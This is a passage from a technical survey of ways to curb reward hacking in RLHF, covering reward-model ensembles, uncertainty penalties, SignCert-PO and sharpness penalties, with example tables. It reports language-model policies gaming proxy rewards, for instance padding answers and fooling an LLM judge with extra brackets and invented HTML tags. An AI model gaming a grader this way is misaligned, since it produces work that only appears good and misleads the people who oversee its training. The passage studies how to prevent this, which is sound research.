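| Variance rule, λ = 1/(2β) | 2.75 | 1.50 | −1.00 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.82 |
| Entropic reward | 2.65 | 1.58 | 0.80 | 1.46 | 1.60 | 1.82 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.63 | 1.82 |

At β = 1, the entropic reward raises the policy's true value from 1.31 to 1.60. Weakening the KL penalty to β = 0.5 now helps, because the policy can move further towards B without moving towards C. One low score for C among the five models is enough to prevent that move, because the entropic reward exceeds the lowest score by at most β log K (1.61 here at β = 1), however highly the other four models score C. If the four high scores were right and the low one wrong, the same rule would steer the policy away from an excellent response.

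The variance rule gives C a reward of −1 at β = 0.5, although no model scored it below 0. That figure follows Hahami and colleagues in dividing by K − 1 to compute the variance. Coste and colleagues divide by K, which would give C a reward of 0. The rule also penalises high outliers as much as low ones. If four models scored a response at 1 and the fifth at 6, the variance rule at β = 0.5 would give it −3, while the entropic reward would be 1.11.

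Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives poor estimates of the later terms of the series. Even the variance estimate is uncertain by about 71% with five models. But their setting of λ = 1/(2β) is far from anything Coste and colleagues tried. A KL penalty of β = 0.01 would give λ = 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used 0.5 for best-of-n and 0.1 in PPO runs. Those results therefore provide little evidence about the recommended setting, and Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments.

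### A Bayesian reading of the same uncertainty

The same distribution p can also raise the reward. In a common Bayesian account of reinforcement learning, each response is either "optimal" or not, and the probability that it is optimal is exp(r/β), with rewards shifted so that the highest is zero. The reference policy is the prior, and the trained policy is what Bayes' rule gives after learning that the response is optimal. If r is uncertain, the probability becomes an average over p, and the effective reward is:

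β log E_p[exp(r/β)]

Because the exponential grows quickly, high possible rewards count for more than low ones. At β = 1, the four models that score C at 5 would each multiply C's weight by 148, and the fifth would multiply it by 1. The average multiplier is 119, which corresponds to a reward of 4.78. C's probability rises to 0.35, and the policy's true value falls to 1.06, below the 1.31 obtained with the mean reward.

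This optimism comes from the exponential likelihood, and Bayesian reasoning doesn't require it. Expected reward is linear in r, so averaging the ordinary training objective over the possible rewards gives the same objective with the mean reward. Reward hacking is one reason to be more pessimistic than this, because training searches for high scores and so tends to find outputs whose reward is overestimated.

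### Errors that all the models share

If all five models score C at 4, there is no disagreement to penalise. The mean, the minimum, the variance rule and the entropic reward all give C a 4. At β = 1 the policy still chooses C 20% of the time, for a true value of 1.31.

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues studied this problem in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). As Ono and colleagues summarise the finding, the policy still exploits a misleading feature when every model in the ensemble relies on it. Hahami and colleagues report that, in the same work, taking the minimum reward across the ensemble sometimes did worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its models were too similar.

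Reward models that differ only in their random seed are likely to share any error that comes from the data, such as a preference for longer responses. The random label flips in Coste and colleagues' experiments have no consistent direction, so they are an easier test for ensembles than a bias that raters share.

Developers can also use an uncertainty estimate to decide when to seek a better judgement. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sends uncertain cases to a stronger but more expensive language-model judge and uses the fast reward model for the rest. In the example, a judge that recognised padding would resolve the disagreement over C. But if the reward model were confidently wrong, the case would never reach the judge.

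### A confidence region for one reward model

An ensemble requires the developer to train several reward models and run them all on every response. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) estimate uncertainty from a single model instead. A reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the embedding e, and computes the reward as φ · e, where φ is a list of weights. They treat the embedding as reliable because pretraining on a large body of text shapes it, and φ as uncertain because it depends only on the preference data.

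The matrix M, apart from a small term that makes it invertible, is the sum of eeᵀ over all the responses in the preference data. The uncertainty of a new response is:

U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

U is small if the embedding resembles those in the data and large if it points in a direction that the data rarely cover. The constant b sets the level of confidence. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true reward is within U plus a constant of the estimate. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, so it motivates the formula for real reward models but does not guarantee that the bound holds for them.

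Subtracting U from each reward would work like the variance rule. Their method, Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO), instead lets an adversary choose one set of weights for all responses, within the confidence region around the estimate φ̂. It also subtracts the reward of some reference responses, such as good answers written by people. With g for the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses, the worst case has an exact form:

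φ̂ · g − b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

The penalty is zero when the two averages are equal and grows as the policy moves in directions the data don't cover. Training still includes the usual KL penalty.

A single adversary for all responses is less pessimistic than a separate one for each. Suppose there are two possible reward functions. One gives response X a reward of 2 and response Y a reward of 0, and the other reverses them. Separate adversaries would score both responses at 0. A shared adversary has to choose one function, and a policy that gives X and Y equally often gets an average reward of 1 under either. In the conference version, *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO uses the same uncertainty less conservatively than a penalty on each response, because the length of an average of vectors can't exceed their average length.

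They first tested the estimate itself by training 7-billion-parameter Llama policies against proxies of the same size, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. U was positively correlated with the gap between proxy and gold reward, about as strongly as the disagreement among three 7-billion-parameter models was. The disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models correlated much more weakly with the gap, and on Reddit summaries the correlation was negative.

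The main comparison of AdvPO with other methods used reward models trained on human preferences for chatbot dialogue and for summaries. GPT-4 and human labellers together judged the policies trained against these reward models. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won, tied and lost.

| Opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
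| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| PPO with U subtracted from each reward | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Variance rule, three 3B models | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| Variance rule, three 7B models | 29.3 / 48.8 / 21.9 | 60 / 7 / 33 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

AdvPO won every comparison, but much of its advantage on summaries comes from the reference responses, since it beat a version of itself without them by 74% to 17%. The fairest test of the adversary is the comparison with PPO using the same reference responses, which AdvPO won by 55% to 39%. The policy with a penalty on each response had no reference responses, so AdvPO's win over it doesn't show that a shared adversary is better.

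### Distance in a compressed representation

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, change the reward model so that unusual responses are easier to recognise. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short random vector s before computing the reward. Its training loss combines the Bradley-Terry loss with a penalty on the KL divergence between the distribution of s and a standard normal. The penalty discourages the model from storing information in s, so it should keep what predicts people's preferences and discard the rest.

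They then compared responses from before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 marked a response as reward hacking if it was needlessly cautious, off target, verbose or repetitive. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the marked responses lay far from those of the starting model in the space of s, while the other responses overlapped with them. Miao and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward:

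√((s − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (s − m))

The vector m and matrix S are the mean and covariance of s over the starting model's responses. They define the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation from m as larger in directions where those responses vary little. It resembles AdvPO's U but measures distance from the starting model's responses instead of the preference data.

Like the KL penalty, this penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, but it ignores probabilities. It barely penalises a familiar answer in rare wording, but can heavily penalise a common response with unusual content. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a Llama 2 policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty, followed by how often it preferred the opponent. The remaining cases were ties. The reward models were trained on the first two datasets, while AlpacaFarm and PKU-SafeRLHF test the policies on prompts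 from outside that training data.

| Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM, no penalty | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 28.6 / 27.6 | 41.3 / 18.1 |
| InfoRM, KL penalty | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 | 40.6 / 18.6 | 31.5 / 27.3 |
| Ordinary reward model, KL penalty | 66.3 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 16.1 | 45.5 / 17.4 | 47.3 / 12.6 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 45.5 / 16.7 | 51.3 / 14.9 | 38.1 / 21.8 | 53.1 / 11.0 |

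How much the distance penalty helped depended more on the type of request than on whether the prompts were familiar. It made little difference on general requests but helped on safety prompts, where InfoRM alone still led to some reward hacking. The KL penalty worked nearly as well on safety prompts but limited the policy's improvement on general requests. With Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, InfoRM without any penalty did worse than an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty on both safety datasets, so the better reward model didn't remove the need for a constraint.

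These results depend heavily on GPT-4, which both identified the hacked responses and judged the policies. Outliers were also no longer a reliable sign of hacking when measured in an ordinary reward model's internal representation. This is a reason for caution about methods such as AdvPO that use ordinary embeddings, although AdvPO uses a different distance, which did track the error in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

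### The sign of the advantage

Because the sign of a response's advantage decides the direction of its update, Ono and colleagues ask how much the reward model would have to change before the sign flipped. As in AdvPO, the reward is a weighted sum of features, w · h plus a constant, and only the weights w are uncertain. Changing w by δ changes the advantage of response j by δ · (h_j − h̄), where h̄ is the average feature vector of the group. The most damaging δ points directly along or against h_j − h̄, so the smallest change that can flip the sign has length:

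Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

This radius is small if the response scores close to the group average or has unusual features. Their method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), assumes that w could be wrong by up to ε and replaces each advantage with its worst case:

(1 − ε/Δ_j) A_j

If Δ_j is much larger than ε, the update hardly changes, but if Δ_j is smaller than ε, the factor is negative and the update reverses. The method sets ε so that Δ_j falls below it for a chosen share of the responses in the current batch. A share of 40% worked best for the smallest model, which means that training reversed 40% of the updates.

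The running example needs features before this can apply to it. Suppose the reward model has one feature for substance and one for length, with values (1, 0) for A, (2, 0) for B and (0, 4) for C, and adds them with equal weight. This gives the proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 4, and giving length no weight would produce the true rewards. For a group with one of each response and ε = 0.6:

| Response | Proxy advantage | Radius Δ | Adjusted advantage | True advantage |
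|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.33 | 1.00 | −0.53 | 0 |
| B | −0.33 | 0.20 | +0.67 | +1 |
| C | +1.67 | 0.59 | −0.04 | −1 |

The adjustment corrects the signs for both B and C, although the true weights differ from the learned ones by 1, more than ε allows. The result is sensitive to ε. At ε = 0.5, the adjusted advantage of C is +0.24, so training would still make C more likely, though more slowly than without the adjustment.

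SignCert-PO has a separate adversary for each response, the design that Zhang and colleagues consider too pessimistic. Ono and colleagues defend it on two grounds. First, advantages within a group always add up to zero, so a shared adversary aimed at lowering their total has no effect. Second, a shared adversary that lowers the average reward corrects every response along a single direction in feature space. The size of the correction varies with a response's features, but it doesn't depend on how close that response's advantage is to changing sign. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that separate adversaries are more conservative, because the worst cases for different responses may require incompatible weights.

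### How the methods compare

Ono and colleagues compared these methods using 8-billion-parameter gold models, or GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger policies. The baseline was Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. They also included behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), which Juntao Dai and colleagues published in 2025. BSPO is meant to keep the policy to responses that the data-generating policy could plausibly produce. It uses a threshold, which Ono and colleagues set between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. BSPO would probably not exclude C, whose reference probability is 0.02.

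The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to the dataset's reference response, with the standard deviation over three runs. Entries without a standard deviation come from one run.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7 ± 0.2 | 27.3 ± 0.3 | 25.2 ± 0.4 | 35.6 ± 0.4 | 37.8 ± 0.7 | 47.9 ± 0.6 |
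| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 ± 5.4 | 66.9 ± 3.1 | 63.6 ± 6.5 | 89.9 ± 2.3 | 26.9 ± 5.1 | 42.3 ± 4.0 |
| Variance rule | 6.1 ± 3.6 | 59.6 ± 5.3 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 ± 1.2 | 78.3 ± 0.7 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 ± 2.6 | 58.1 ± 1.0 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 ± 7.0 | 48.6 ± 0.9 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 ± 2.0 | 66.0 ± 1.9 | 72.0 ± 4.2 | 91.2 ± 0.8 | 48.6 ± 2.1 | 50.8 ± 3.4 |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings, though its lead with Qwen 3B was within the variation between runs. It added almost no training time, whereas AdvPO took about 50% longer per step than Dr.GRPO. A separate judge, Gemma 3 27B, ranked the methods for Pythia 1B in the same order.

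The variance rule did worse than the starting model on Pythia 1B, unlike in Coste and colleagues' results. This version used three reward models and penalised their standard deviation instead of their variance. Larger reward models didn't help; three 1-billion-parameter models gave 5.9%. In one sample, the trained policy's summary of a post about dating mostly repeated the word "help". The three reward models may all have overrated such text, in which case their disagreement would not have revealed the problem.

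Most of SignCert-PO's 39-point gain over Dr.GRPO on Pythia 1B comes from avoiding a collapse late in training. Dr.GRPO peaked at 55.8%, so a developer who knew when to stop training could have had most of the benefit. Unusual features also explain less of the gain than the theory might suggest, since a simpler version that weighted responses only by the size of their advantage reached 54.3%.

On summarisation with Qwen 1.5B, SignCert-PO did clearly worse than BSPO and slightly worse than Dr.GRPO. Its best result came from the weakest setting tested, which reversed 10% of updates. As that share rose to 50%, the win rate fell steadily to 53.6%, while the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses rose from 67.1% to 71.7%. A policy can therefore stay where the reward model is accurate and still produce worse summaries, because it misses improvements as well as avoiding errors.

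The method was also less useful when the reward model had overfitted. After 20 rounds of generated preference data, all six settings on Pythia 1B did worse than Dr.GRPO's 64.1%, although these were single runs. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by its gold win rate. Without a gold model, a developer would have to choose the share of reversed updates another way. On Pythia 1B, the choice between 10% and 40% changed the win rate from 20.3% to 60.0%.

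SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty. On Pythia 1B, the gold reward collapsed at a KL coefficient of 0.001 with or without SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO had a higher win rate and a higher gold reward than Dr.GRPO at the same coefficient.

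## Penalising sharp optima

Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacked rewards often correspond to sharp optima, so they penalise sharpness instead of distance from the reference policy. Their method uses only the gradient of the policy's own training objective, whereas measuring a reward's uncertainty requires extra reward models or features saved from the preference data.

### Flat and sharp optima

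Let θ be the weights of the policy's network and J(θ) the average proxy reward of its responses. A maximum of J is flat if small changes to the weights barely lower J, and sharp if some small change lowers it a lot. For example, suppose two policies at maxima of J both earn an average reward of 3. If the most damaging weight change of a given size lowers the first policy's reward to 2.9 and the second's to 1, the second policy is at the sharper maximum.

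In supervised learning, researchers have long linked flat minima of the loss to good performance on new data. Ackermann and colleagues instead link flatness to the accuracy of the reward. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer full marks only when it has a particular layout, so a small change in layout loses the reward. A correct answer should keep its reward under many wordings and layouts.

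A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* doubts that hacking is more brittle in general. Nothing in a reward function marks hacks as a separate category, so sensitivity to weight changes seems unlikely to distinguish them. The running example gives this doubt some support, because a reward model that favours length will score almost any padded answer highly, whatever its wording.

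### The gradient-norm penalty

Training minimises the loss L = −J, with gradient g. The penalised loss is:

L(θ) + (γ/2) ‖g(θ)‖²

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. Differentiating the penalty gives γHg, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. This matrix is far too large to compute for a language model, but Hg is just the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along g. Two gradients are enough to estimate it:

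g₁ = g(θ), g₂ = g(θ + εg₁)

θ ← θ − η [g₁ + (γ/ε)(g₂ − g₁)]

The learning rate η sets the size of the update, and ε sets the size of the temporary step, which goes in the direction that lowers the reward. All the experiments used ε = 0.001. If the gradient changes a lot over the temporary step, the loss curves sharply there and the correction is large.

The method is closely related to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced for supervised learning in 2020. SAM minimises the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, which for small ρ is about L + ρ‖g‖. In practice, it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, returns to the original weights and applies that gradient. If γ equals ε in the update above, g₁ cancels, leaving g₂. Ackermann and colleagues set both to 0.001 in their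 mathematics experiments, so those runs were very close to SAM.

Strictly, g₂ should be computed from responses that the shifted policy generates. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the original responses and shift only the network's main layers, not its input or output layers. On eight GH200 processors, generating responses took 7.4 seconds per step. The update took 60 milliseconds without the penalty and 150 with it, so the penalty made the whole step about 1% longer.

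These shortcuts also seemed to improve the results. In summarisation, with one run at each of four penalty strengths, the best win rate was 58.4% with reused responses and 53.0% with fresh ones. Using fresh responses is closer to the theory but makes the gradient estimate noisier, which may be why it did worse.

### From a flat maximum to an accurate reward model

Ackermann and colleagues' argument has three premises.

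**The penalty favours flat maxima.** This is a familiar result in supervised learning, where the size of the gradient limits how much the loss can change between nearby settings of the weights. But the gradient is zero exactly at any maximum, however sharp, so the penalty separates flat from sharp maxima only in the surrounding area, where the gradient grows faster around a sharp one. The penalty therefore works only if training approaches maxima gradually or noise keeps it hovering near them.

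**At a flat maximum, the policy rarely gives two similar responses with very different proxy rewards.** The proof assumes a policy whose response is a list of numbers, as in robot control, equal to a mean plus Gaussian noise Z. Changing the weights moves the mean. If no small weight change costs more than h in reward, then shifting the responses by up to some distance D costs no more than h either. The proof also assumes that the slope of the proxy reward changes by at most m per unit of distance. The slope at the mean response is then at most:

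G = h/D + mD/2 + m E‖Z‖

Two responses within a distance δ of each other can differ in proxy reward by more than K only if at least one of them is further than (K/δ − G)/m from the mean. A response that far from the mean is unlikely when G is small. But a reward model with abrupt errors has a large m, which makes the bound weak in the case that matters most. The proof also gives only an upper bound on D, whereas a guarantee of robustness would need a lower bound.

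**Such pairs show that the reward model is wrong.** This premise assumes that the true reward changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance. Two responses within δ of each other then have true rewards that differ by at most ℓδ. If their proxy rewards differ by more than K, and K is larger than ℓδ, the reward model must be exaggerating the difference. Compared with the true reward, its Bradley-Terry loss is higher by at least:

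2(σ(K) − σ(ℓδ))² × P(such a pair)

For K = 2, ℓδ = 0.5 and a 10% chance of drawing such a pair, the extra loss is at least 0.013.

This inequality shows that sharp reward differences between similar responses imply errors, but a reward model can be badly wrong without such differences. Removing these pairs therefore removes only one source of error.

### Language, and optima that are flat but wrong

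A language model chooses discrete tokens, so it has no mean response that a weight change could shift slightly. There is also no obvious way to measure the distance between two responses. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring it in a representation of meaning, such as the model's internal activations.

The true reward may still not be smooth. Two solutions to an equation can be identical except that one ends in "12" and the other in "13", and only one of them is correct. The reward could still be smooth under a distance that put these answers far apart, but that distance would have to reflect correctness, which the reward is supposed to measure. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward in reasoning tasks may jump in this way.

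The assumptions fit images better, since a slight change to the pixels should rarely change an image's quality. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) trains image generators on gradients from a flattened reward, perturbing both the images and the weights. It reports less reward hacking, but the evidence comes mostly from proxy measures, along with a limited human study.

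Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the penalty could draw training towards maxima that are flat but wrong, although they saw no sign of this. The running example has such a maximum, where the policy always gives C. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per response, and each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The component of the gradient of J for response y is then π(y)(r(y) − J). The gradient's length is 0.34 for the reference policy, 0.50 for the β = 1 policy and 0.58 for the β = 0.5 policy, so it rises as the policy starts to exploit C. But it is only 0.02 at β = 0.25, where 99% of responses are C, and zero for a policy that always gives C.

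That policy also has the highest possible proxy reward, so it maximises the penalised objective for every value of γ. The penalty can slow or redirect the path towards C, but it can't make another policy optimal. The same problem affects larger models, because any policy that always gives the same response to a prompt has advantages of zero, and so no gradient. A developer who monitors the gradient norm for signs of hacking could see the norm fall as the hacking becomes complete.

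### Resetting the reference policy

Ackermann and colleagues also study an indirect way to reach flatter regions. They train with a KL penalty but replace the reference policy with the current policy every 200 gradient steps. The ProRL project introduced such resets in 2025 to stop the KL term from outweighing the reward.

In theory, a reset should only weaken the penalty. If each round of training reaches its optimum, k rounds give a policy proportional to π_ref exp(kr/β), the same policy as a single round at β/k. In the running example, two rounds at β = 2 give the β = 1 policy, and four rounds give the β = 0.5 policy, whose true value is 0.54.

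To test this on real models, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. No fixed β matched the gold reward reached with resets. Lowering β to β/k in round k did better than keeping it fixed, but still worse than using resets. At the point where the theory predicts that runs with and without resets produce the same policy, their proxy rewards were similar, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward.

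The proposed explanation is that ordinary gradient descent drifts towards flatter regions late in each round. After a reset, the gradient norm jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient norm, the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses, and sharpness all fell. Sharpness was measured as the largest fall in reward over 32 random changes to the weights. The next round therefore started where the reward model was more accurate.

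The experiment is good evidence against the weaker-penalty explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of flatness. Resets also hold the policy near the good region found in the previous round, which a penalty tied to the original reference can't do. Ackermann and colleagues give this as the reason resets beat the staged β.

The next table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary.

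| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets raised GRPO's win rate by 8 to 16 points in three settings and made no difference in the fourth. The smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them. In the single runs mentioned above, the direct gradient penalty reached only 58.4% on Pythia 1B, so it may be less effective than resets on this task.

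### Results for the direct penalty

The main tests of the direct penalty used Qwen 2.5 models. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels and judged the trained policies against reference responses. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the reward came either from a rule that checked the answer or from a 1.5-billion-parameter language-model judge that was given the correct answer. Both rewards included a bonus for formatting. The table gives win rates for AlpacaFarm and accuracy for GSM8K, in per cent.

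| Method | AlpacaFarm 0.5B | AlpacaFarm 1.5B | AlpacaFarm 3B | GSM8K rule 0.5B | GSM8K rule 1.5B | GSM8K judge 0.5B | GSM8K judge 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 | – | – | – | – |
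| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The benefit was clearest with the language-model judge. Without a penalty, the models learned to mislead its scoring with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early and then fell, and the 1.5B model ended far less accurate than it started. In the 0.5B runs, the gradient norm rose as the hacking began.

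On AlpacaFarm, the advantage over KL was under 2 points for the two smaller models and 6.4 points for the largest. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process, including reward model training, twice more for the 1.5B model. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty all three times, but resets did best with the most accurate of the three reward models, at 42.4% against 40.2%.

The KL penalty may have been at a disadvantage in these comparisons. On GSM8K, the researchers didn't tune the strength of either penalty, but they tried two learning rates for the gradient penalty. They also put the KL term in the loss, whereas Shah and colleagues got better models with K1 in the reward. Neither point seems likely to explain the whole 12-point gap for the 1.5B model with a judge.

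On MATH, a harder set of problems with a rule-based reward, the 1.5B model started at 46.3%. It reached 54.8% with no penalty and 57.6% with the gradient penalty. The researchers grouped the test questions by how well the starting model did on questions of the same topic and level:

| Starting accuracy of the group | Start | No penalty, step 250 | No penalty, step 1,000 | Gradient penalty, step 250 | Gradient penalty, step 1,000 |
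|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 11.7 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| 20–40% | 31.9 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 39.8 | 41.8 |
| 40–60% | 49.1 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.9 | 58.7 |
| 60–80% | 68.0 | 76.2 | 73.9 | 75.7 | 76.5 |
| Above 80% | 83.0 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 89.2 |

Ackermann and colleagues conclude that unpenalised training focuses on easy questions at the expense of hard ones. The figures only partly support this. After step 250, accuracy without the penalty rose only in the easiest group, but it fell most, by 2.3 points, in the second-easiest. The results fit a general decline late in training at least as well.

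The most direct support for the theory comes from a summarisation run with the 0.5B model. A strong gradient penalty reduced the reward model's loss on the policy's responses below its level at the start of training. Neither the KL penalty nor resets did this.

### Flat rewards in robot control

Robot controllers satisfy the Gaussian assumption much better than language models do. Lee and Yoon (2025) argued in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a policy at a flat maximum tolerates small errors in its actions, and Ackermann and colleagues adapted this argument for their second premise.

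Lee and Yoon illustrate the effect of penalising sharp optima with an agent that has to reach a goal beyond two obstacles. Ordinary PPO learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap where a slight slip causes a collision. PPO with SAM learned to keep a safer distance from the obstacles.

They then trained three simulated robots under normal conditions and tested them with noisy actions, a heavier torso or a more slippery floor. They also compared SAM with Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), which trains an adversary to disturb the robot. Each cell gives the average reward for PPO, RARL and PPO with SAM, in that order.

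| Test condition | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4,758 / 4,996 / 6,523 | 3,217 / 2,819 / 3,766 | 4,883 / 4,020 / 5,129 |
| Noisy actions | 1,469 / 3,412 / 4,949 | 1,467 / 1,645 / 2,312 | 607 / 764 / 2,033 |
| Torso 20% heavier | 3,865 / 6,016 / 6,210 | 1,556 / 3,078 / 3,508 | 782 / 4,343 / 5,284 |
| Friction 12% lower | 4,774 / 6,516 / 6,539 | 1,580 / 2,161 / 2,728 | 4,756 / 2,828 / 5,134 |

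SAM had the highest reward in every cell. Part of its lead came from higher reward under normal conditions, but it also lost less reward when conditions changed. On HalfCheetah with noisy actions, the policy kept 76% of its normal reward with SAM and 31% without it. Small differences mean little here, because RARL's normal score on HalfCheetah varied from 4,996 to 6,561 between tests. SAM did slightly worse than the alternatives when friction was extremely high.

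The proof covers only errors in actions. Lee and Yoon offer an informal argument for changes in physics or reward. They tested reward errors by adding random noise during training, and SAM's performance again dropped less than PPO's. But this noise averages to zero, so the policy has no consistent error to exploit, and the experiment doesn't test reward hacking.

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) changes the method to measure distance by KL divergence instead of by the difference in weights, because two networks with similar weights can behave very differently. It uses the Fisher metric, which approximates KL divergence, to find the worst policy within a given distance of the current one. It then updates the current policy with the gradient computed at that worst policy. The paper shows that, under a normal approximation to the uncertainty in the weights, this is the same as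 improving the most plausible of the policy's worst-performing versions.

For a simple Gaussian policy, the change affects rare actions most. With a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, a bad action 3 standard deviations from the mean has about 30% more influence on the update, while an equally rare good action has about 24% less. This would slow the rise of a response like C, whose proxy advantage is positive, but also the discovery of a rare excellent response by just as much.

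Mani and colleagues added the method to several existing safe-learning algorithms and tested them on four simulated control tasks. The method improved safety, reward or both, and made episodes with very high costs less common. The Fisher metric consistently did better than plain distance between weights. The researchers tuned the new method's settings but kept those of the original algorithms fixed, which gives the new method some advantage.

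### Sharpness-aware training for language models

In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) tested whether SAM helps models keep their success rate over many attempts, which training on checkable rewards often lowers. They applied SAM at regular intervals during training, with no KL penalty. They describe this as the first use of SAM in language-model post-training, but *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) appeared seven months earlier.

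They combined SAM with GRPO and two of its variants, on two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In all six combinations, the share of competition problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points, while accuracy on one attempt fell by at most 0.4 points. Each result averages three runs, and the 95% intervals overlap in every comparison, so the consistency of the gains is more persuasive than any single one. After GRPO training, the Qwen model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems, all of which the starting model could solve. Adding SAM reduced this to 2.8%.

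The trade-off was larger in programming. In a separate training run, GRPO solved 56.7% of problems on one attempt and 85.6% within 256 attempts. With SAM the figures were 54.5% and 89.6%, and the untrained model reached 91.5% within 256. A step with SAM took 0.43% longer than an ordinary step. These experiments don't test transfer to new tasks, because each model was trained and tested in the same domain, either mathematics or programming.

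*Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (Le, Ngo Van and colleagues, 2025) includes some unfamiliar data. The method gives less weight to tokens the policy is unsure about, because these tend to produce the largest gradients. The paper justifies this with a bound on performance on new data. The bound includes a term that grows with √(number of weights/number of training examples), which is about 550 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 10,000 examples, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing a token's weight also shrinks its gradient without necessarily moving the policy to a flatter region.

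The method still did better than GRPO in practice. On logic puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy rose from 42% with GRPO to 63% with the method, and its accuracy on the hardest puzzles rose from 29% to 44%. The broadest test used seven question sets, some from outside the training data, which the models answered with a search tool. Average accuracy rose from 13.8% to 27.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model, and from 35.5% to 39.7% for a newer 4-billion-parameter one. About half of the newer model's gain came from one set, Bamboogle, on which the older model did slightly worse than with GRPO.

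## Excessive caution and the choice of strength

Every penalty and worst-case term has a setting that controls how cautious training is. Too little caution permits reward hacking, and too much prevents improvement. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote worse summaries the more updates SignCert-PO reversed. Wang and colleagues argue that maximising worst-case value is too cautious by design, and propose minimising worst-case regret instead. With either objective, the strength is hard to choose well without measuring the true reward.

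### From worst-case value to worst-case regret

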